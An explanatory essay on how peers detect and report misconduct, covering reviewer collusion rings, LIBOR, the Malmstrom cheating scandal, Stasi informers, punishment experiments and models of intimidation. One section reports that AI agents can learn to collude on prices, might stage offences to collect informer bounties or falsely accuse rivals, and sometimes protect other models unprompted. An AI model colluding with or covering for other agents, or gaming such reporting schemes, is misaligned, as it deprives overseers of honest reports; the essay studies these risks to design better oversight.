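In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring among reviewers for an AI conference. Large conferences of this kind have about 5,000 reviewers, who bid for the papers they feel qualified to judge. Reviewers can't see the authors' names, but members of a ring tell one another the titles of their papers. They conceal their connections, bid for each other's papers (sometimes from duplicate accounts), and write very positive reviews. They occasionally send threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they discover.

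Such a ring is hard to spot because honest reviewers often disagree, and a weak paper that gets in doesn't look especially suspicious. In 2014, two committees at a leading machine-learning conference reviewed the same sample of papers, and one rejected almost 60% of those the other accepted.

The programme chairs, who run the reviewing, discovered the ring after extensive analysis. They could probably notice a pattern across many papers more easily than any single reviewer could. Littman did not name the conference or give details of the evidence, so readers can't check how strong the case was.

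Investigators published much more about the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). That June, researchers asked the two professional societies behind the conference, ACM and IEEE, to investigate widespread rumours of improper influence on its reviewing. ACM's staff and ethics committees found nothing tangible. A separate committee, which investigated at the same time, consisted of two leading members of the conference's programme committee and two senior researchers from outside it, according to *Information about the ISCA'19 investigation*, a notice from ACM's computer-architecture group, SIGARCH. None of them had reviewed the paper in question. They questioned its reviewers and, in SIGARCH's *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, reported no evidence of misconduct in the review process.

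According to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), in January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential reviewer comments and submission details, and a witness emerged whom the first investigators had not interviewed. ACM set up a new committee, screened its members for conflicts of interest, and hired outside lawyers and forensic investigators. They contacted about 75 members of the programme committee, interviewed roughly 20 people in depth, and examined several devices.

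This investigation found that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores, and had promoted a submission by asking others to draft messages for the review system. An author had pressed a co-author to go ahead with a paper despite the co-author's repeated doubts about its results. ACM's penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban. The investigators also found breaches of confidentiality at two other conferences.

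The first investigators may have been honest, but they relied on what reviewers told them, and people who have broken the rules are unlikely to volunteer it. The later team, who were outsiders, had the leaked documents and could search devices. Even so, ACM suspected that some people had not been fully candid, and it could not tie every sign of wrongdoing to a particular person. The leak was crucial to the later team's success, and it probably came from someone with inside access.

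During the second investigation, ACM SIGARCH announced that members had come forward with allegations about other conferences, including direct requests to support a paper under review. They may have been waiting for a sign that somebody would act.

Conferences can also make favours harder to exchange. ACM SIGARCH and IEEE TCCA's *Best Practices for Conference Reviewing* (2021) forbids using bidding to assign papers, and keeps reviewers' names from the rest of the programme committee until it meets. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign papers without closed loops. In a loop of three, Ana reviews Martin's paper, Martin reviews Chloe's, and Chloe reviews Ana's, so everyone can repay a favour without any two people reviewing each other. Removing the loops prevents this within one conference, but Martin can still return Ana's favour at another conference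 or the following year.

### The banks that oversaw LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Each day, a panel of banks submitted estimates, and each rate was the average of the estimates left after dropping the highest and lowest. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of contracts that used these rates at $300 trillion or more.

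The banks had two reasons to submit false figures. Traders could make money if the rate moved in the right direction. In a crisis, a bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked weak, so its managers might prefer to submit a lower figure. One bank could usually move the average only slightly, so a dishonest trader had a reason to seek help from other banks.

The banks' trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran LIBOR. A committee oversaw it, with subcommittees to investigate suspicious figures and act against offenders. The review found a substantial overlap between the banks that supplied the figures and those that oversaw the process, and warned that the overseers might not have enough incentive to enforce the rules objectively. It also questioned whether the enforcement body had the expertise, staff or penalties to do its job. The public did not know who sat on the committee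 or whether it had acted against anyone.

If several banks were submitting low figures to look healthy, a committee member who challenged a rival's figure would invite questions about his own bank's. The banks could therefore cover for one another, and the arrangement could fail, without a bribe, a meeting or a spoken agreement.

Regulators in several countries, investigating since 2009, exposed the misconduct. In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million over LIBOR and a similar European rate, and American authorities fined it $360 million. Barclays had taken its traders' requests into account in its submissions and had also tried to influence other banks' figures for the European rate. Its staff had raised LIBOR problems three times with the bank's compliance department, which failed each time to deal with them properly.

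The regulators were slow to act. The American case covered misconduct that began as early as 2005, and submitting LIBOR figures was not itself a regulated activity in Britain. The Wheatley Review is good evidence that the committee was badly designed to catch manipulation. It does not establish that committee members knew about the manipulation and hid it, because it did not examine allegations against particular banks or people.

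HM Treasury recommended less openness in one respect, a three-month delay before publishing each bank's figure. Publishing the figures daily had made it easier to manipulate the rate and, presumably, to check that a partner had kept a promise. HM Treasury also recommended a new administrator, legal regulation, outside audits, and checks of the banks' figures against real transactions. It kept a role for the banks because they understood the market, but it wanted other users of LIBOR on the oversight committee as well.

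### Silence without a bargain

Ana might protect Martin even if he knew nothing damaging about her and had nothing to offer her. Tirole counts affection and respect among the hidden transfers between watcher and watched, and notes that people may fear hurting someone they deal with face to face. Grouping friendship with bribery makes sense in a model, since both can keep a supervisor quiet. But a university that wants to end the silence needs to know whether bribery or friendship is causing it.

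Even officers who have never taken a bribe can follow the police code of silence, an unwritten rule against informing on fellow officers. Some may keep quiet out of loyalty to partners they trust with their lives. Others may disapprove of what they saw but fear that colleagues will shun them or be slow to answer a call for help. An internal affairs unit can investigate, but Tirole remarks that having a special corps to check the police "does not solve everything", because somebody then has to check the special corps.

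Leniency works best against a corrupt bargain, in which both parties have something to confess. It offers little to an officer whose only fault was staying silent. Rotating officers would also help against bargains, and it may prevent some of the loyalty that builds up between partners, though the police might lose teamwork they need.

A loyal friend may be more willing to speak up if the consequences are proportionate. Some doctors who stayed silent about an unfit colleague thought the punishment would be excessive. If Ana could ask a statistician to check the animal records before the paper went out, she could stop the false result without ending Martin's career. Such a mild response would be a poor one to a reviewer ring, because its members would lose only one paper and try again.

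Someone who is afraid to report needs protection and a channel outside the group. Letting several witnesses report together would also help, since nobody would stand out. Penalties for silence could make things worse for junior people under pressure from senior ones. Littman wrote that a junior researcher in computer architecture may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible collusion ring. Littman hoped that publicity would help others who were trapped to get out.

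Outsiders can find it difficult to tell why people are silent. One clue is whether reports increase when a university introduces a truly anonymous channel. If they do, and the new reports turn out to be true, fear was probably holding some people back. If they don't, people may be staying silent out of loyalty or to protect a bargain, or they may have nothing to report.

### Rewards for AI agents that inform

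*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes similar measures for groups of AI agents. Under its leniency scheme, the first agent to stop colluding and hand over its records would escape punishment, and later ones would get less leniency. The platform could also pay bounties. An agent that noticed others taking turns to win auctions, for example, could report the pattern and collect a reward once an overseer had verified it.

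The paper also describes a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for programs that set prices. If one program cuts its price and the others cut theirs to punish it, the platform makes up the first program's lost revenue. Each program then has a reason to cut its price before the others do, because punishment would no longer reduce its revenue. If the rule works as intended, the programs return to competitive prices straight away, so the platform never has to pay.

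Like people, agents might falsely accuse competitors, retaliate against informers, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, as Ana and Martin could by staging an offence. Agents' reports may be harder to verify than people's, because an agent may offer only a summary or a probability that nobody can readily check.

Other problems are more specific to AI. A developer can copy or restart an agent under a new name, which erases its record and makes threats of future punishment ineffective. An agent that learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal state that corresponds to knowing about the collusion, so it would have nothing to confess. Some experiments also suggest that AI models sometimes protect other models without being offered anything, in which case a bounty may not address their motive.

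The experiments the paper cites mostly test other measures. Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated pricing programs that reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Keppo and colleagues (2025) found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms differed. Neither result depended on one agent informing on another, and Chica and colleagues could see every price.

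The paper's evidence for bounties is mainly about people. Experience in American financial regulation suggests that paying informers a share of the fines can bring in many more high-quality tips. Unlike a person, who can spend the money, an agent responds to a bounty only if its training or instructions make it do so. To test whether bounties work on agents, researchers could plant collusion among some agents, offer the others bounties for verified reports, and count how many colluders those others caught and how many innocent agents they accused.

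## Can peers punish misconduct, and whom do they punish?

So far, Ana has needed an integrity officer to act on what she saw. Her laboratory could instead use a peer sanction, a punishment that members of a group impose on one another. For example, her colleagues could stop sharing equipment with Martin or leave him off the next paper. The group could then complete the last step of the detection chain without an outsider, as long as it punished the right person.

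### Villages that police themselves

Some of the best evidence that peer sanctions can work comes from shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals. Each user gains by taking more than their share, but if everyone does so the resource runs out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed such resources themselves, some for centuries. They included Swiss and Japanese villages with common mountain land, and farmers who shared irrigation water in Spain and the Philippines. Her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

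Ostrom looked for features that the long-lasting arrangements had in common. The users had a say in the rules. The monitors were users themselves, or answered to the users at least in part. Sanctions were graduated, so the penalty depended on how serious the offence was and on the circumstances. Users could also settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes another condition, which no group can meet alone: outside authorities must not challenge the users' right to set up their own institutions. (Researchers at Google DeepMind later drew on Ostrom's work for their experiment with a hundred AI agents.)

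This suits a canal where farmers take water in turn, because the next farmer is already waiting at the gate and loses water if his neighbour runs over time. He knows the rule, can see the offence and bears most of the loss, so he has no reason to leave the watching to someone else. Graduated sanctions also make it easier to speak up, because a farmer can complain about a neighbour without ruining him.

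A laboratory differs in most of these respects. Martin's deletion harms patients and readers he will never meet, while his colleagues may gain from the paper. Students leave after a few years, whereas Ostrom found resources in good condition where users had a long-term interest in them. Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014) quotes her warning that in some settings people "will grab like mad". Her list describes arrangements that lasted, so we can't infer from it how often groups that adopt the same rules will succeed.

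### Paying to punish

Villages differ in so many ways that it is hard to know how much the punishment itself contributes. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, isolated its effect in a laboratory game with 112 students. (The journal version is Fehr and Gächter (2000).) Four anonymous players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player who contributed *gᵢ* earned

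$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps his 20 while the other three contribute everything, he earns 44 and they earn 24 each.

In half of the rounds, players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher one token, but giving the same person ten points cost 30. The three contributors could make free-riding unprofitable by spending one token each. Their three points would cut the free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing.

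A player who cares only about money would still not spend that token in the last round, because there is no future behaviour to influence. If everyone expects this, the threat of punishment has no effect in the last round, and by the same reasoning it has none in any earlier round. Economic theory therefore predicts that nobody will punish or contribute. The table shows players' actual average contributions, out of 20.

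| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players directed most of their punishment at free-riders. In the stable groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Players in these groups who were punished for contributing fewer than 20 tokens raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time.

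In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less than groups that could not. With stable membership, the groups that could punish were earning more by the fourth round, but with changing members this took until the ninth. By the last round, when there was less to punish, they earned about 20% more with stable membership and 10% more with changing members.

Anger probably explains why people paid to punish. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18, and their median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Sigmund (2007) notes that contributions also rose in a later experiment by the same researchers. Players in that experiment knew they would never meet again, so anyone who reformed a free-rider was helping strangers.

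These results are encouraging for mutual monitoring, since people will accept some loss to punish a cheat. But the computer displayed every contribution accurately, so nobody had to detect or prove the offence. Ana's colleagues, by contrast, would have to decide whether to believe her about three missing rows.

### Punishing the people who contribute most

A few players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished people who had contributed more than average. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that this was common in some places. They ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. The researchers defined antisocial punishment as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

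Average contributions, again out of 20, show how much the effect of punishment varied. These are six of the 16 cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat were slightly more cooperative than students in Boston until they could punish one another. Across all 16 cities, punishment raised contributions at least somewhat in 11 and made no clear difference in the other five. When punishment was allowed, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

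Punishing contributors can cancel the incentive created by punishing free-riders. A player who contributes all 20 tokens gets 8 back, so he loses 12. If free-riders receive five punishment points and contributors none, free-riding loses him 15 tokens, and he is better off contributing. If both receive five points, he loses 15 tokens either way and is again 12 better off keeping his 20. Everyone also ends up poorer, because the punishers had to pay as well.

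Revenge seems to be one motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had been punished in one round did more of it in the next, even though they didn't know who had punished them. They may have guessed it was the high contributors. Other players may have resented looking bad by comparison, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. Antisocial punishment, as defined here, also includes punishing somebody for contributing the same amount as oneself, and some players who did this may have been trying to raise the whole group's contributions.

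A laboratory could easily punish its most careful member too. If Ana publishes her raw data and explains every excluded animal, colleagues who don't will look worse, and they can retaliate by leaving her out of projects. Under the police code of silence, officers similarly shun a colleague who reports misconduct.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people trusted the law less and were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and formal law enforcement are complements, so peer punishment may work best where the courts and police already work well. If so, peers may not be able to fill in for a missing authority. However, the evidence is only a correlation across 16 groups of students, and one group can't represent a country. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* also cautions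 against reading the pattern as a contrast between democracies and autocracies, because the Chinese group showed relatively little antisocial punishment.

### Denouncing the neighbours

People can report someone to an authority for punishment instead of punishing him themselves. This gives a person with a grudge much more power, because he can have his enemy imprisoned just by writing a letter. It also makes lying useful, whereas in the games a player could punish a contributor but couldn't make him look like a free-rider.

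*Judge Thy Neighbor* (Bergemann, 2019) compares denunciations under the Spanish Inquisition, in Romanov Russia and in Nazi Germany. Bergemann explains why people denounced others by looking at the institutions they lived under and the incentives those institutions offered. Where the authorities offered no incentive, people often denounced others out of personal resentment. Loyalty and ideology mattered less than ordinary local interests, yet the denunciations still helped the authorities control the population.

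Waxman (2019), in a review also titled *Judge Thy Neighbor*, retells the story of Maria von Lingen, a Silesian countess who listened to the BBC in the summer of 1942, when this was illegal. She forgot to change the station before leaving for Italy, and her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid found the radio still tuned to the BBC. The Gestapo would have struggled to discover this without someone inside the house. Peers see more than an inspector does, whether the law is just or wicked.

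A malicious report can also be true. If a rival reports Martin out of spite, the three mice are still missing, and an officer would be wrong to dismiss the report because of its motive. But a person who wants to hurt an enemy may not care much whether the accusation is accurate. He also chooses to report people he dislikes, so popular offenders may go unreported even if every report is true.

Making it easy to report can bring in many accusations motivated by personal grudges. According to a newspaper commentary in the Sun Journal, unsigned accusations of insufficient patriotism flooded local committees during the French Revolution, and the accusers were often acting on personal grudges, even though a denunciation could lead to somebody's death.

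### What informers cost East Germany

Even people who are never accused may suffer from wondering who is reporting on them. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned volunteers away, which may have kept out some people with grudges.

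Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated the lasting effects of Stasi surveillance on trust and income. They could not just compare heavily spied-on counties with the rest, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. Instead, they used differences between Stasi districts, a method their 2019 working paper sets out in detail. East Germany's government was highly centralised, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, so two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could be much alike and still have different numbers of informers.

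In simplified form, the researchers estimated

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta S_c + \nu_b + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *Yᵢ* is the later trust or income of person *i*, and *S_c* is the share of informers in the county where that person lived before the Berlin Wall fell. The term *ν_b* is the same for both counties in a border pair, so *β* comes from comparing neighbouring counties. The last term, *εᵢ*, covers everything else that affects *Yᵢ*.

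One of the two counties might still have had more informers for a local reason, such as an active opposition. The researchers therefore predicted each county's share from the average in the rest of its district. Suppose the other counties in one district average 50 informers per 10,000 people, and those in the neighboring district average 30. The prediction uses only this difference, which local conditions in either border county can't have caused.

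Lichter and colleagues' 2019 working paper found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of informers (roughly 14 more per 10,000 people, where the average was 38) lowered trust in strangers, which a survey measured in 2003 and 2008, by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also lowered monthly income by €84, or about 5%, raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and made them less likely to intend to vote.

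The design depends on neighbouring counties being alike in everything but spying. The researchers found no clear differences between neighbours in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment before East Germany existed, but with 102 observations they could have missed small ones. They also estimated the effect of the Stasi as a whole. It had people imprisoned, kept suspected dissidents out of university and spread damaging stories about them, so the loss of income may not come only from distrust.

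An integrity hotline does none of this and should do far less harm than the Stasi did. But scientists share data and admit mistakes because they trust one another. If Martin thinks every remark may go into a file, he will stop asking Ana whether an exclusion looks reasonable, and she will lose her best chance to prevent a bad one.

### Who checks the accusation?

Rewards and easy reporting encourage honest witnesses, but they also attract people who are mistaken or malicious. Let *m* be the share of people who have committed misconduct, *h* the chance that a guilty person is reported, and *k* the chance that an innocent one is. The share of accused people who are guilty is

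$$\frac{mh}{mh + (1-m)k}$$

Suppose 20 of a university's 1,000 researchers have falsified data. At first, colleagues report 40% of the guilty and 0.5% of the innocent, which gives 8 true reports and about 5 false ones. The university then offers rewards and a simple anonymous form. Colleagues now report 80% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent, which gives 16 true reports and about 20 false ones. The university learns of twice as many real cases, but most of the people reported are innocent. AI models that audit other AI models have the same problem with false alarms.

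If the university punishes everyone who is accused, the new scheme is probably worse than the old one. Suppose instead that an investigator confirms 90% of the true reports and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The university then punishes about 14 guilty people and one innocent one. However, somebody has to investigate 36 cases instead of 13, and the process is still unpleasant for the people wrongly accused, who go through it for a few months.

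A verifier may also reduce false reports, since people have less reason to invent a case that will fail when checked. That may be why rewards under the False Claims Act, which requires the informer to prove the fraud in court, did not lead to more frivolous suits.

Peers can verify an accusation themselves when anyone can inspect the evidence. If a farmer says his neighbour left the water gate open, the others can walk over and look. This is presumably one reason Ostrom's communities could settle disputes with little effort.

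Punishing misconduct is much harder when the accused controls the evidence. A colleague can't make Martin hand over his records, for example. The first investigators of the ISCA conference had the same problem because they relied on what reviewers told them.

Peers can punish the wrong people even when they have good evidence. The students in Athens and Muscat knew exactly what everyone had contributed, and some still punished the contributors. Colleagues who depend on Martin, or compete with him, may be no fairer. Peers from elsewhere have less at stake and can still judge the science. The university could seize the records, remove the names, and ask two biologists from another institution whether the three mice were really ill.

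## What does it prove when everyone is watching and nobody reports?

A university that never receives a complaint about its researchers has good reason to think they are honest only if dishonesty would probably have led to a complaint.

Suppose misconduct is present in 10% of research groups. In those groups, colleagues see it with probability 0.9, recognise it with probability 0.5 and report it with probability 0.4. The integrity officer then hears from 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%, of the guilty groups. (The last step in the detection chain, the response, doesn't matter here, because the question is only whether anyone reports.) If nobody makes false reports, Bayes' rule gives the probability of misconduct in a silent group:

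$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.82}{0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9} \approx 0.084$$

Silence lowers the probability that a group is guilty only from 10% to 8.4%. Among 1,000 groups, 82 of the 100 guilty ones are silent, along with all 900 innocent ones. If the chain reported 90% of guilty groups, only 10 of them would be silent, and the probability would fall to about 1.1%. The officer sees an empty inbox in both cases, so she can't interpret it without knowing how often the chain reports a guilty group.

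Ten years without a report are less reassuring than they sound, because people who kept quiet in the first year will probably keep quiet in the tenth. If every guilty group had an independent 18% chance of reporting each year, ten years of silence would lower the probability of misconduct to about 1.5%. But suppose half the guilty groups have a 36% chance each year and the other half never report because of a code of silence. The average in the first year is still 18%, but after ten years of silence the probability of misconduct is about 5.3%, and further silence will hardly reduce it.

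Silence across a whole organisation can even be a bad sign. With 100 groups and the same 10% rate of misconduct, a chain that works 90% of the time would produce a year without reports about once in 12,000 years. One that works 18% of the time would produce such a year about once in six. An officer who trusts the 10% figure and hears nothing from any of the 100 groups should suspect that people aren't reporting.

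### The missile officers at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. In 2014 about 200 officers there served on launch crews, and each took three written tests a month. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, so officers felt they had to score 100%.

Commanders personally monitored these officers' daily operations and inspected constantly. The officers also had a duty to report under the Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said at a Defense Department briefing (2014) that this duty included telling superiors about compromised tests.

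From November 2011 to November 2013, officers at Malmstrom shared test answers by text message, and nobody reported it. Burns (2014), in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, describes four junior officers at the centre of the exchange. The tests covered the handling of orders to target and launch missiles, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer.

The Air Force eventually investigated 100 officers. One team reviewed 88 of the cases and confirmed 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists 74 who had sent, received or asked for answers and only five who had known about the cheating without taking part. So nearly everyone who could have reported the cheating would also have had to confess to it. If each of the 79 had independently had even a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them stayed silent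 would have been less than 2%.

The cheating was exposed from outside, by investigators looking into drug use by two officers at a base in California. Text messages led them to Malmstrom, where they found test answers on officers' phones. According to the official report, as cited in Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, the cheating might never have come to light without the drug case. Garamone writes in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* that when commanders then spoke to the crews, 17 more officers admitted they had known about shared material, so they had evidently recognised the cheating and not reported it.

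Their superiors had received some reassurance in the meantime. In April 2013, well into the second year of cheating, General Mark Welsh, the head of the Air Force, received a review of the nuclear mission. PBS quotes him as writing that it gave him no reason to suspect "a larger, hidden problem". (His spokeswoman later said he had read the review as dealing mainly with organisation, and less with personnel and attitudes.)

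The investigators concluded that no commander had known about this particular cheating. But Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2% of the officers surveyed agreed, at least to some extent, that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer. Both findings may be true, because "improper behaviour" covers more than swapping answers. The Air Force removed nine commanders for failing to supervise their crews, and the head of the wing resigned.

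Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. Investigators had held interviews and focus groups there, and he had asked every crew member in the missile force about compromised tests. But he had no phone evidence from those bases, and several reporters at the briefing doubted that his questions were enough. The officers who confessed at Malmstrom did so after investigators had found the messages, so officers elsewhere had less reason to confess. The Associated Press also reports evidence that instructors at the California base that trains new crews had led students to expect help on tests. The cheating may still have been confined to Malmstrom, but the denials from other bases are weak evidence of that.

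After the scandal, nearly the whole missile force took the exam again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6% of 472 officers passed, about the usual proportion. This fits Wilson's claim that the officers who cheated didn't need the answers to pass. They were mostly turning good scores into perfect ones, so anyone watching the pass rate would have seen nothing odd.

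### The spies at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, at least three Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Army security officers guarded the site and censored the mail. Scientists had to keep their work from outsiders, but the director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted them to discuss it freely among themselves.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. The Americans had accepted his British security clearance. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, and in 1945 he gave a courier detailed information about the plutonium bomb. His colleagues saw him as quiet, hard-working and good at his job. He was entitled to know most of what he passed on, and he met the courier away from the laboratory. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass,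 an army machinist, also passed information to the Soviets.

Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 without being caught. American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams, which led investigators to him in 1949. He confessed in January 1950, more than five years after he had arrived at Los Alamos. His courier's arrest led investigators to Greenglass. The telegrams also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and nobody charged him. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

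People at Los Alamos did notice some rule-breaking. Bunn and Sagan (2014) mention in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that the physicist Richard Feynman cracked safes there as a prank to show how poor the security was, and was barred from certain facilities as a result. Feynman was loyal and conspicuous, unlike Fuchs, who did nothing that looked wrong.

Fuchs's colleagues seem to have kept quiet because they knew nothing, and the officers at Malmstrom because they were involved. In the detection chain, *s* was close to zero at Los Alamos and *t* at Malmstrom. Lectures about speaking up might have helped at Malmstrom but would have been useless against Fuchs. From outside, both groups would have looked loyal and well guarded.

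### Warning signs that went nowhere

Bunn and Sagan collected cases in which colleagues saw much more than Fuchs's colleagues did. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive.

Removing an officer took a great deal of paperwork, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move to Fort Hood, so his colleagues at the hospital would soon stop having to deal with him even if they did nothing. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was emailing a suspected terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring the messages. One office checked his evaluations, found only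 praise because his superiors had kept quiet about their concerns, and took this as evidence that the emails were research.

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required his coworkers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did.

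Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. The study started from people who had gone on to commit sabotage, so this figure doesn't show that almost every case was preventable. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, and that 97% of saboteurs and 5% of everyone else do something worrying. Then only about one in 500 employees who do something worrying is a saboteur, so many of the people who ignored such signs were making a reasonable guess.

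Malmstrom and Los Alamos present a similar selection problem. If a lieutenant had reported the first text message in 2011, the sender might have received a reprimand, and hardly anyone outside the base would have heard of it. Suppose colleagues quietly stop 90 of every 100 cases and the other ten grow into scandals. Anyone who studies only the scandals will find that colleagues failed every time. Famous failures show that a closely watched group can stay silent for years, but not how often this happens.

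### Few complaints may mean effective threats

Witnesses may also stay silent because the culprit has frightened them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal who relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to act against an agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

Suppose Ana is the only witness to Martin's misconduct, and the integrity officer investigates only when Ana complains. Martin then knows that any investigation means she complained. He can threaten to ruin her career if one begins, and if she believes him, she says nothing. There is no investigation, so he never has to carry out the threat. The officer sees no complaints and no retaliation, and may take both as signs that the system is working.

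Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal whose investigations follow complaints too closely will stop receiving complaints. She has to sometimes investigate without a complaint and sometimes not investigate after one, so that an investigation is weaker evidence that somebody complained.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this can work. Suppose an investigation costs Martin 80, and taking revenge on Ana costs him another 100, perhaps because it may expose him. The officer now investigates 60% of laboratories with a complaint and 30% of those without one. If Martin threatens Ana and she stays silent, he still faces a 30% chance of an investigation, after which he must take the revenge he promised or lose his credibility. If he leaves her alone and she complains, he faces a 60% chance of an investigation but no need for revenge. His expected losses are

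$$0.3 \times (80 + 100) = 54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 80 = 48$$

so he does better to leave her alone. Ana also gains some deniability. If Martin had thought there was an even chance that she would complain, an investigation raises his estimate to two in three, where before it would have made him certain.

The drawback is that the officer drops four complaints in ten, including good ones, and many witnesses already think reporting is futile. She could investigate 90% of complaints instead, but with these numbers she would have to inspect at least 40% of the laboratories that nobody had complained about.

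If the scheme works, complaints will rise even though researchers behave no worse. A university that judges its departments by how few complaints they generate would wrongly conclude that conduct had worsened, and one that rewards managers for low numbers might too. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that a principal can still learn from unverifiable reports, provided she accounts for how her own policy affects what people are willing to say.

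Combining complaints from several witnesses doesn't necessarily produce strong evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) presents a preliminary model of a court that combines accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence. In the model, when the punishment is severe and witnesses risk retaliation, their reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and offences are frequent.

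### For show, or for deterrence?

An organisation may keep a monitoring system because outsiders like to see it, even if it never catches anyone. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures to appear legitimate, then keep them well away from their daily work. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the related argument that auditors increasingly check whether an organisation has a system of controls instead of checking the work itself, and that their approval gives comfort even when it reveals little.

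Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving a hallway that led to weapons-grade material had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Employees would have known that stealing material was easier on Thursdays, but a visitor impressed by the two detectors might not have.

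Monitoring may deter people even if it produces no reports. Suppose Martin would gain 10 by deleting the three mice and lose 80 if a colleague reported him. Even an 18% chance of a report gives him an expected loss of 14.4, which is more than he would gain, so he leaves the data alone. Ana then has nothing to report, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that her monitoring had no effect.

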